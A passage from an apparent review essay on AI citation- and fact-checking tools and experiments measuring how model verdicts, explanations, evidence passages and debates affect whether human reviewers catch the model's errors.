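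A more public option is a bot that tags doubtful text for everyone to see. A Wikipedia editor suggested one on Wikimedia Phabricator that would compare a whole article with its sources, put a warning around any unsupported text, and mark the article as automatically reviewed if it found nothing wrong. Most flags on Wikipedia would be false alarms, and readers would see them. If the flags were private suggestions instead, an editor could dismiss the false alarms first.

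A tool can also highlight text without judging whether a source supports it. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes InkSync, a writing tool that highlights AI-written text when it appears to contain new information and prompts the user to verify it. This leaves the user with more to check, but the highlight doesn't indicate what they will find.

### RefVerifier from upload to verdict

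RefVerifier combines many of these features. The reviewer uploads a manuscript, and the software works through it in four stages:

1. **Finding claims.** The software finds the sentences with citations. A language model sorts the claims by type, such as causal or statistical, and works out which part of a sentence each reference covers. If a word like "it" is unclear, the model rewrites the claim.
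2. **Finding sources.** The software looks up each reference in scholarly databases and marks it as suspicious if, for example, the title and authors don't match. It then searches for a free copy of the full paper.
3. **Finding evidence.** The model reads the cited paper and picks out relevant passages.
4. **Giving a verdict.** The model returns one of four labels and an explanation. By default it does this in the same step as finding the evidence.

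The reviewer sees the manuscript on the left, with its citing sentences highlighted. Clicking a highlighted sentence opens a card with the verdict and explanation, and clicking a passage on the card opens the cited paper at that passage.

The labels can be misleading. "Not supported" officially means that the source contradicts the claim, and "not enough information" means that the tool could not reach a confident verdict. A source that never mentions the subject, like the moth study cited for electronic devices, could therefore get a label that sounds like a technical problem. Conversely, some respondents to Mocan and colleagues' survey reported that the tool returned "not supported" after obtaining only the first few pages of a paywalled paper, when it should have warned that it could not read the source.

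In the test on eight manuscripts, the tool found 91% of the evidence passages that the annotator marked, but only 53% of the passages it returned were among those. The other passages may still have been relevant, as the researchers point out, but they gave the reviewer more to read. The 91% is probably too high, because the annotator started from the tool's suggestions and added to them.

In the earlier stages, the software was better at finding citing sentences than at retrieving the cited papers. In one test on plain text, it found all 578 citing sentences and wrongly marked only 12 others. But the researchers found that 7% of the papers it downloaded were not the cited work, so a reviewer who goes straight to the highlighted passage may be reading the wrong paper. The software also missed free copies of 113 of the 421 references for which it found no full text.

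A typical manuscript had about 60 claims and 39 references, and the tool took 11 minutes to process it, mostly fetching papers. The researchers did not measure how long reviewers took to check citations with or without the tool.

### Reviewers who would recheck a flag but might accept a clean verdict

Mocan and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to try RefVerifier on a manuscript and then rate it on a seven-point scale. The median rating was 6 for each of usefulness, ease of learning, and the tool's ability to identify claims, find evidence and reach verdicts.

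Respondents gave a median of 7, the highest possible score, when asked whether they would recheck a "not supported" verdict. When asked whether they would accept a "supported" verdict without review, their median was equivalent to 3, which the researchers label "disagree". (They report it as "5, corresponding to 3", presumably because that question's scale was reversed.) So respondents were certain they would recheck a "not supported" verdict, but only mildly opposed to accepting a "supported" one without review.

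This difference matters because a reviewer who rechecks only flagged citations will correct the tool's false alarms but keep every fault it missed. Even a reviewer who starts by rechecking all citations may well stop rechecking the ones the tool passed, because few of them turn out to be faulty. With the Wikipedia script's error rates and the average share of faulty citations in medical journals, about half of the flagged citations would be faulty, but only one in 15 of those the tool passed.

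The respondents may also have been more careful than most reviewers. Six of the 11 said they often look at cited sources when reviewing, and two said they rarely do. But the survey did not test whether they would notice a citation wrongly marked "supported".

Neither of these questions covers "partially supported", the label respondents complained about most. If reviewers learn that it usually reflects a small difference in terminology, they may ignore it even when it marks a real overstatement.

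### Coloured sentences in SVS

SVS uses colour to direct readers to the doubtful parts of a summary. The software splits each sentence into claims, and a model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence. The sentence's background colours show the proportion of claims with each label. Readers can open a sentence to see its labelled claims, then open an explanation and the relevant sentences in the source documents.

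Xu and colleagues demonstrate this with a summary of news reports about Hurricane Harvey. One sentence states that the storm intensified over unusually warm water and made landfall as a Category 5 hurricane. Its background is part green, because the reports support the claim about warm water, and part red, because they describe the storm as Category 4 at landfall. The reader can go directly to the error. The risk is that an entirely green sentence gives the reader no reason to look further, even if the model is wrong. The original sentence stays on screen beside its claims, so a careful reader can at least check whether the software changed the meaning when it split the sentence.

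The researchers tested SVS with 18 people, each of whom used three layouts with a different set of 60 documents. The first layout was a plain list, the second arranged documents by their relevance to the summary, and the third placed similar documents near each other. Participants did ten tasks with each layout. They scored an average of 6.3 out of 10 with the list and 8.6 with each of the other two. They took an average of 12.3 minutes with the list and 8.2 minutes with the relevance layout.

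The large gains were mostly on tasks such as identifying topics and finding relevant documents. Three of the ten tasks were about support, and on those the layout made little difference to accuracy. In one, participants had to select the documents behind a sentence's verdict. They were more confident with the layout based on the summary than with the list, by half a point out of seven, but no more accurate.

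The study can't show whether coloured verdicts help or mislead people, because all three layouts had them. Participants could also have answered some of the questions about support from the labels alone. For example, when they had to find the contradicted claim, one claim might already have had a "contradicts" label beside it. To find out whether people catch the model's mistakes, the researchers would have needed to include wrong labels and score the answers against the documents.

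### Ratings and evidence of better checking

People can like a tool that doesn't help them find more faults. Lee and colleagues showed RefLens to 35 students and researchers, who rated it on a five-point scale. The average ratings were 4.34 for overall value, 4.15 for information quality and trust, 4.19 for usability and 4.28 for intention to use it. Lee and colleagues concluded that the study demonstrated "strong utility and trustworthiness".

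The ratings support only the narrower conclusion that people who had seen a demonstration liked the tool and expected to use it. The study doesn't report whether participants found more faulty citations, or found them faster, with RefLens than without it. High trust is desirable only if the verdicts are accurate, and the ratings might be just as high if RefLens persuaded people to accept wrong ones. Lee and colleagues list broader accuracy tests as future work.

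RefVerifier has similar ratings and several measurements of the software's accuracy, but no measurements of reviewers' accuracy. Alaexis has measured how often the Wikipedia script is right, but not what editors do with its verdicts. Phlsph7's script and Veracity have worked examples but no user ratings. SVS is the only one of the six with measurements of people's speed and accuracy, and these concern the arrangement of documents.

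*Attribution Gradients* comes closer to measuring what people learn from a source. Its interface shows the claim, the supporting and opposing evidence, and the context of each excerpt in one view. Participants used it to revise AI-written answers, and their revisions suggested that they had taken in more information than with a simpler interface. Better revisions are stronger evidence than high ratings, but they don't show whether people would catch a wrong verdict.

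## Experiments comparing the full source, retrieved passages and model explanations

In March 2026, Irons and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, measured how often people catch a model's mistakes with three kinds of help that a citation checker can offer: the whole source, a few passages from it, or a model's explanation. Participants checked answers that a model had extracted from articles, such as where a study took place. This is similar to checking whether a cited source supports a claim, with the answer as the claim and the article as the source.

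### The CSIRO experiment

The researchers recruited 162 adults in the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Each person checked 15 answers, five for each of three articles about protecting threatened animals. The answers covered the study's location, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

The model, gpt-oss-20b, got all 15 answers right, so the researchers had it write a plausible wrong version of each one. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. One article described research in Scotland on the capercaillie, a large grouse. The right answer about technology was camera traps, and the wrong one was drones with thermal cameras. The right answer about the main finding was that putting out food for predators had cut nest predation from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was that the feeding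 had raised breeding success by 35%.

The participants formed three groups of 54. One group could open the whole article as a PDF and search it. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to BM25, a formula that scores passages by shared words. The third group saw an explanation written by the model. Everyone then marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
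|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The passages cut the average time for correct judgements by 28%, and the explanation cut it by 45%. The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, so the explanation looks like the best choice on these two measures.

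The acceptance rates are more worrying because the explanation group accepted far too many answers. Since 70% of the answers were right, a careful group should accept about 70%. The article group came close, and the passage group accepted slightly too few.

Participants in all three groups were about equally confident, with averages between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5. The explanation group trusted the explanation no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. However, they gave higher trust ratings to the AI that had written the answers, averaging 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the article group and 4.3 in the passage group.

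### How many wrong answers each group caught

The averages in the table are enough to work out each group's detection rate, the share of wrong answers that it caught. Let d be the detection rate and a the share of right answers that the group accepted. A judgement is correct if the participant accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so:

accuracy = 0.7 × a + 0.3 × d

The accepted answers are the right ones that participants accepted plus the wrong ones that they failed to catch:

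acceptance = 0.7 × a + 0.3 × (1 − d)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes a and leaves:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.6 × d − 0.3

d = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

For the article group, d is (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.3) / 0.6, or 74%. Substituting d into the first equation gives a.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
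| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

People who read the model's explanation missed about 60% of the wrong answers, while those who read the article missed about 25%.

These rates are approximate because 30% of 15 answers is 4.5, which is not a whole number. If everyone had seen four wrong answers, the detection rates would be 77%, 85% and 39%. With five, they would be 71%, 78% and 41%. In either case, the explanation group's rate is much lower than the other two.

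The derived rates also fit the paper's analysis of the wrong answers, which it presents as a chart with statistical tests. The explanation group scored 1.18 standard deviations below the article group and 1.78 below the passage group. The paper's sentence on the second gap names the explanation group twice, but one mention must mean the passage group. If the gaps are 33 and 40 percentage points, individual scores would have a standard deviation of roughly 23 to 28 points, which is plausible when each person sees only four or five wrong answers.

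### Why overall accuracy hid the gap

The explanation group was 33 points less accurate than the article group on the wrong answers and 7 points more accurate on the right ones. Wrong answers made up 30% of the total, so the loss on them lowered overall accuracy by 10 points, while the gain on the other 70% raised it by 5. Overall accuracy therefore differed by only 5 points, although the explanation group missed more than twice as many errors.

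Overall accuracy is even more misleading when errors are rare. The next table applies the same detection and acceptance rates to 1,000 answers of which 4% are wrong, as in the earlier Wikipedia example.

| Out of 1,000 answers, 40 of them wrong | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers missed | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 88 | 152 | 19 |
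| Overall accuracy | 90.2% | 84.0% | 95.8% |

The explanation group now has the highest accuracy but still misses the most errors. Someone who accepted all 1,000 answers without reading anything would score 96%, higher than any of the three groups. At these rates, the explanation group is more accurate than the article group whenever fewer than about 18% of the answers are wrong. The average rate of wrong quotations in medical journals is just below that.

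The calculation assumes that people stay as alert as they were in the experiment even when errors are rare, which is doubtful. It also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, although a wrongly rejected citation is more likely to get a second look than a wrongly accepted one. The passage group's 152 wrong rejections would therefore take a lot of time to recheck but do little lasting damage, provided someone could consult the full source.

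### What the CSIRO experiment did not test

The explanations were more one-sided than those from a real support check. The researchers prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether or not the answer was right. For some wrong answers, the model explained why they were wrong despite the prompt, and the researchers kept these explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or not, but the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations. Participants therefore had reason to think they were reading an independent check when they were usually reading an argument for the answer.

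The 41% is therefore roughly the share of faults that people catch when the model has wrongly approved the citation. It doesn't estimate how many faults a reviewer would catch with a real tool, because a real tool would flag many of them. Suppose a tool flags 70% of faulty citations, and reviewers act on all of those flags and catch 41% of the faults that the tool missed. They would catch 82% in total, more than the article group's 74%. This is optimistic, because the faults that a tool misses are probably harder for people too, but the example shows that the experiment doesn't prove that reviewers are better off without a tool.

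The passage and explanation groups could not open the article, so the experiment did not test giving people a source and a verdict together. It also can't show how often people would leave the source unread. The researchers excluded a participant's responses on an article if the person had not opened the PDF, or had opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. They also replaced anyone whose responses were excluded for two or more articles, so the results describe people who looked at the help they were given.

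The participants were members of the public with no stake in the answers. Irons and colleagues note that professionals who care about the quality of their data might accept the model's explanations less readily. The articles were also short and written for general readers, so the full-source group had an easier job than someone checking a citation to a technical paper.

Most of the harm seems to have come from complex answers. The researchers separated short factual answers, such as the location, from lists and summaries, such as the main finding. On the short answers, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. On the lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation, and the difference in acceptance was much larger. The researchers had not planned this comparison and call it exploratory, but the result is plausible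 because a reader can check a short answer by looking for a word like "drone" in a paragraph, while checking a summary requires reading several parts of the article and putting them together.

The same comparison may explain why the passage group rejected so many right answers. The researchers suspect that people tended to reject a summary when three paragraphs were not enough to confirm it. For a citation checker, rejecting a summary in that case is fairly safe, since the next step is to open the source.

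### Passages and explanation together

An older experiment did put evidence and explanation on the same screen. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, recruited 80 people through Prolific and asked each to judge whether 20 claims were true or false. Half were true. Players of an online game had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool other players, so they were harder to judge than most.

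The researchers used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in mid-2023, which is very weak by the standards of late 2026. They gave it each claim with ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and it wrote an explanation that included a verdict. The verdict was right for 78% of claims.

There were five groups of 16 people. One group saw only the claim. The other four also saw, respectively, the ten paragraphs, the explanation, both, or a pair of arguments for and against the claim. The table shows how accurate people were when ChatGPT's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

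| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help at all. The overall averages again hid this, since people were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the paragraphs. The explanation was also faster to use, taking 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 for the paragraphs. ChatGPT alone was right 78% of the time, slightly more often than people in either group.

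Participants who saw both the paragraphs and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they did more than read the explanation. Even so, when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for participants who saw only the paragraphs. If this gap is real, a wrong verdict can mislead people even when they have the evidence and spend time on it.

The gap could also be due to chance, because each person saw only four or five claims that ChatGPT got wrong, which makes about 70 judgements per group. The paragraphs contained everything needed to judge the claim in only 81.5% of cases, and both ChatGPT and the participants did worse on the rest.

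When participants saw only ChatGPT's explanation, their comments show that they most often caught errors by noticing that the explanation contradicted itself (41% of cases). One explanation called a claim about the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave facts about his death and burial that confirmed it. When participants also saw the retrieved paragraphs, they relied on those in 64% of cases and on contradictions in only 16%. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so someone who reads only the explanation would have fewer such clues today.

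### Arguments for and against a claim

Si and colleagues tried to reduce over-reliance with contrastive explanations. They asked ChatGPT to explain why the claim was true and, separately, why it was false, and showed people both answers. Without a single verdict to accept, people have to compare the two arguments.

The paired arguments raised accuracy from 35% with the ordinary explanation to 56% on claims that ChatGPT got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims it got right. Since ChatGPT was right about most claims, the net effect was probably negative. Weighting the results by how often its verdict was right gives an overall accuracy of about 69% for the paired arguments, compared with 74% for the ordinary explanation. The paragraphs alone did at least as well as the paired arguments, within the margin of error, whether ChatGPT was right or wrong.

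This method is weak because a model can write a convincing argument for either side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The model correctly wrote that he ranked fifth when arguing against the claim, but wrote that he ranked third when arguing for it. Without the source, readers could only guess which rank was right. In other cases the model reached the same conclusion in both arguments despite its instructions, which revealed the answer to readers.

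Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) found a similar result in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave people AI answers to science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose problems that participants probably couldn't solve, so they would have to depend on the explanation. Half of the answers were wrong, and each group had 25 people.

People accepted 66% of the answers when they saw only arguments in favour, and 57% when they saw either arguments on both sides or no explanation. The reported averages imply that people rejected about 53% of the wrong answers when they saw both sides, 42% when they saw only arguments in favour, and 47% when they saw no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so these differences could be due to chance.

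In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments on both sides and people who saw the model's raw reasoning had the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, although the raw-reasoning group accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers. The paper's conclusion that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones is therefore too strong.

When a reviewer checks whether a source supports a claim, an argument against the citation might still help them know what to look for. If a paper cites the 1980 letter on opioids for the claim that addiction is rare in patients who take them, a good argument against the citation would include the fact that the patients were in hospital, which the reviewer could then confirm in the letter. Neither experiment tested arguments together with a source.

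### Sources behind a link

Many AI tools put a few links under the answer and leave the checking to the user. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how well this works with 308 people. Each participant answered eight factual yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Participants did not know that Theta was wrong half the time. Its answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

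| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. When Theta gave an explanation, participants rated how well it had justified its answer at 5.52 on a seven-point scale for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. When the researchers added an explanation to the sources, acceptance of wrong answers went most of the way back up.

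The acceptance rates for wrong answers are high because the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, each of which fewer than half of people in a pilot study had answered correctly without help. Many of Theta's wrong answers therefore matched what people already believed, so with no explanation or sources, participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The differences between the rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

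Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, while 45 clicked at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but did not click. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question. Clicking may not explain the whole difference in accuracy, because people who click are probably more careful in other ways.

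Even 37% is a poor result, since the researchers had found the sources relevant and generally accurate. Participants who opened a link had to search a whole webpage for the relevant figure, and peer reviewers also report this as one of the main barriers they face.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves within a short paragraph. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. People still accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The inconsistent explanations were for different questions than the consistent ones, so other differences may have contributed to the gap.

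### Evidence one click away

*Show me the evidence*, published in January 2026, had a more encouraging result. Greta Warren and three colleagues gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. The verdict was wrong for half the claims. Participants had five minutes per claim and could open two evidence documents by clicking boxes on the same page.

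One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. The third group saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the percentage. Everyone then chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

| | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
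| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used wrong verdicts, but far fewer participants opened both documents for every claim when they had an explanation. Participants with explanations seem to have skipped some of the evidence without making noticeably more mistakes.

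This null result doesn't rule out a modest effect. Each group had about 70 people, and each person saw four wrong verdicts, so a rough calculation suggests that explaining the verdict could have raised the use of wrong verdicts by about ten points without the study detecting it. The study also doesn't show that the verdict itself is harmless, because all three groups saw one.

The answer options may also have helped people avoid mistakes. Someone with a vague doubt could choose "do more research" without deciding that the AI was wrong. Participants also chose it for more than a quarter of the AI's correct verdicts. In the CSIRO experiment, people had to call each answer correct or incorrect.

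In a small pilot, participants judged whether the claim was true, with no time limit, and some concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted them to pay attention to the AI's output, so they added the time limit and asked participants whether to use the verdict instead. It seems that some people will read the evidence first if they have enough time and are asked about the claim itself.

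### What could reconcile the results

Three of these experiments compared people with access to sources to people with the same sources and an explanation. The next table shows how often each group avoided the AI's mistakes, which in *Show me the evidence* meant choosing to do more research.

| Experiment | How people reached the source | Source, no explanation | Source and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
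| Si and colleagues | Ten paragraphs on the page | 54% | 43% |
| Kim and colleagues | Three links to websites | 32% | 23% |
| *Show me the evidence* | Two documents, one click away | 64% | 60% (verdict) or 68% (certainty) |

The results conflict less than they appear to. An explanation of why the AI's answer is right lowered the figure in all three experiments, by 11, 9 and 4 points. The 11-point and 4-point drops could be due to chance. All three drops are much smaller than the 33-point gap in the CSIRO experiment, where people with the explanation had no source to compare it with. The most likely reason is that people who can read the source correct some of the errors that an explanation would otherwise lead them to accept.

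The comparison groups also differ. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who saw only the paragraphs had no verdict, so the 11-point difference includes any effect of the verdict as well as the explanation. In the other two experiments, everyone saw the AI's answer or verdict, so the comparison measured only what an explanation added. A citation checker that drops its explanations but keeps its verdicts would avoid only the harm that explanations add.

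The content of the explanations may matter too. In the CSIRO experiment and the one with Theta, the researchers asked a model to argue for answers they knew were wrong. The explanations in *Show me the evidence* pointed to specific parts of the two documents and often quoted them, so participants could check whether the AI had read them correctly. Some participants wrote that they spotted its errors this way. The paper suggests that such explanations may mislead people less than a smooth summary, but warns that a model could quote selectively, which would be harder to notice in a long document.

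The design can't separate this from the effect of having the evidence close at hand. Sun (2026), a co-author of the study, acknowledges in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that easy access to the evidence may have made up for weaknesses in the explanations. To test this, researchers would have to give some participants the same explanations without the documents.

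Another study gives some support for showing evidence in its original place. *PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that highlights the evidence for an AI's answer on the webpage itself. The extension raised people's accuracy from 71% to 86% on right answers and from 60% to 70% on wrong ones. People confirmed right answers in 71 seconds instead of 82, and took about as long as before on wrong ones. By contrast, the highlights in *HoT* linked an AI's answer to the question and made people worse at spotting wrong answers. The results may differ because *PageGuide* sends people to a text that the model didn't write.

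Participants in all of these experiments had more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer usually has. Between 22% and 50% of the AI's answers or verdicts were wrong, and nobody had to check more than 20 items. Reviewers checking a long manuscript with few faults would probably open fewer sources than these participants did.

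## Which parts of the model's output mislead people

A model's output can include a verdict, an explanation, quotations and a confidence score, and most of the experiments so far showed people several of these at once. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) varied which parts of a fact-checking model's output each group of raters saw. The raters judged whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. They checked the sentences against the web, not a given source, so their task was broader than checking whether a source supports a claim.

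The 1,918 sentences came from answers the chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when it was still called Bard. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the majority label was treated as correct.

The fact-checking model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is weak by the standards of late 2026. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, copied quotations, explained what they showed about each claim, and gave a verdict of accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict. Their confidence score was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. In this study, verdicts with higher scores were more often correct.

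### Sending the least certain cases to people

The model was right about 87.7% of the sentences. A single rater without help was right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of five or six raters did better but was still less accurate than the model (the paper gives the vote's accuracy as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another).

The researchers used the raters' majority vote only for the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower. On those sentences, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the vote there cut the errors on those sentences from 111 to 80, which reduced the total from about 236 to 205 and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

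This method is called selective prediction. *SemanticCite* proposes using it for citations by sending low-confidence verdicts to a human. The method's main weakness is that nobody checks the model's confident mistakes. In the DeepMind study, about 125 of the 236 errors were in sentences that people never saw. Even if the raters had judged all 280 sentences sent to them perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

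The gain of 1.6 points over the model alone may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on. A range of other thresholds below 74% also beat the model, so the gain doesn't depend on that exact choice. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, avoided this problem by fixing their threshold in advance. They accepted a cheap model's confident verdicts on other AI systems' output and sent the rest to a slower model instead of to people. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. Routing by confidence worked less well on examples whose style was designed to fool the judge.

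The threshold that maximises overall accuracy isn't necessarily the best one for checking citations, where a missed fault usually matters more than a false alarm. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a rule that lets the user decide what share of unsupported citations the tool must flag, such as 90%. The software then uses citations that people have already labelled to find a score threshold that catches at least that share. The guarantee holds only if the new citations resemble the labelled ones, and a weak model may have to flag many sound citations to meet it. The guarantee also covers only what the tool flags, so a reviewer can still misjudge a flagged citation.

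### Ten displays

Jain and colleagues tested ten options for what to show a person when a case reaches them, each on a separate group. The groups averaged 72 people. One group had no help. Another saw the model's search results, with links and short extracts, and a third saw those results plus the quotations the model had selected as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of the explanation, the verdict and the confidence score. The last group saw two outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

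The next table shows how often single raters were right about the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45% is an estimate from the other numbers in its row, because the paper doesn't include that figure.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
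| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, explanation and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposed outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the search results with evidence significantly raised overall accuracy. The gain was six points, assuming a starting point of 67.3%. One chart's caption gives 69.3%, which would make the gain four points, but 67.3% fits the paper's other numbers.

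The gain is uncertain because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. If none of them had any effect, at least one would still produce a result this strong by chance about a fifth of the time. Showing evidence also did not do significantly better than most of the other displays. When the researchers repeated the comparison and paid raters a bonus for accuracy, evidence added only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

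Raters in the DeepMind study took longer with every kind of help than without it. Search results alone slowed them down the most, and evidence also added a lot of time, perhaps because raters followed the links. In the CSIRO experiment, passages were faster to use than the full article, but the alternative there was reading a whole document, while unaided raters in the DeepMind study could stop searching whenever they liked.

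### Explanations and verdicts when the model was wrong

The evidence for harm is stronger. When raters saw the evidence, explanation and verdict together, their accuracy rose from 71% to 86% on the sentences that the model got right, the largest improvement of any display. It fell from 61.5% to about 45% on the sentences that the model got wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed.

The explanation seems to have mattered because it led people from the evidence to a conclusion. Raters who saw the same kind of evidence without the explanation or verdict did no worse than unaided raters when the model was wrong. The quotations came word for word from web pages, so they could be useful even when the model drew the wrong conclusion from them. A reviewer could likewise read the 1980 letter's sentence about hospital patients and notice that the claim is about long-term treatment, even if the model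 missed the difference.

It is less clear whether a verdict alone misleads people. Showing the verdict with a confidence score significantly lowered people's accuracy when the model was wrong. Accuracy was also lower with the verdict alone, but that drop could be due to chance. This doesn't show that a verdict alone is safe, because at least one display that the paper counts as causing no significant over-reliance had almost as large an effect as the verdict with its score, and only just missed the usual cutoff for significance.

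The confidence score did not protect people either. All 280 sentences had low scores, yet raters who saw the scores still followed many of the model's wrong verdicts. People do pay some attention to such numbers, but that doesn't mean they can tell which verdicts are wrong. In *Show me the evidence*, participants used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was below.

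Paying people to be accurate didn't solve the problem either. In the bonus experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. On the sentences that the model got wrong, unaided raters scored 67% with the bonus and 61% without it. But raters with the bonus who saw the model's explanation and verdict again did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus.

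### Two opposed arguments

In the DeepMind study, showing raters two opposed outputs stopped them from simply accepting one verdict, but this group also had the lowest accuracy of the ten. These raters did about as well as people with no help, whether the model was right or wrong. As with the contrastive explanations described earlier, preventing over-reliance also removed the benefit of correct advice.

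The design may be partly to blame. Raters had to read twice as much text as with the next longest display, and the researchers suspect that many ignored it. The model also hadn't been trained to argue both sides, and neither output responded to the other.

Longer debates have had better results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and participants could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. In other sessions, a single adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer, and accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

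In the sessions with one adviser, a single argument often persuaded participants. When they were wrong at first and the adviser was right, 75% switched to the right answer, but when they were right at first and the adviser was wrong, only 49% kept their answer. Schemmer and colleagues proposed these two measures of reliance, and the second is low enough here to indicate serious over-reliance.

Debate can help people even when they only read it and ask no questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read finished debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known developments in science and technology. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above chance, while a single adviser again produced no gain. Accuracy started below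 chance partly because the researchers made sure that about half of the participants held a false belief about the topic.

In both of these experiments the two sides answered each other, which could explain why the debates did better than the DeepMind display. A rebuttal can point out what the other side left out, which readers of two separate arguments have to work out themselves. But neither experiment included a group that saw only the evidence, so they don't show that a debate is better than reading the source. Rahman and colleagues' debate sessions also averaged about 11 minutes per claim, which might be acceptable for the three to five citations that a paper depends on, but not for a hundred.

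### How much of the 91.3% came from practice

The DeepMind study's best-known result combines routing with evidence. The researchers repeated the evidence display with 264 people to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. Together with the model's verdicts on the rest, this gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, two points higher than with unaided raters.

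However, the unaided ratings came from the first wave of the study, and people from earlier waves could take part in the repeat, so the raters who saw the evidence had had more practice. A final wave gave some practised raters no help, which makes it possible to estimate how much the practice mattered.

| Wave | Help on the uncertain sentences | Average ratings per sentence | Overall accuracy with routing |
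|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 5.5 | 89.3% |
| Repeat | Search results and evidence | Matched to the first wave | 91.3% |
| Final | None | 3.6 | 90.3% |
| Final | Search results and evidence | 3.6 | 90.5% |
| Final | Evidence, explanation and verdict | 3.6 | 89.3% |
| Final | The same with a confidence score | 3.6 | 88.9% |

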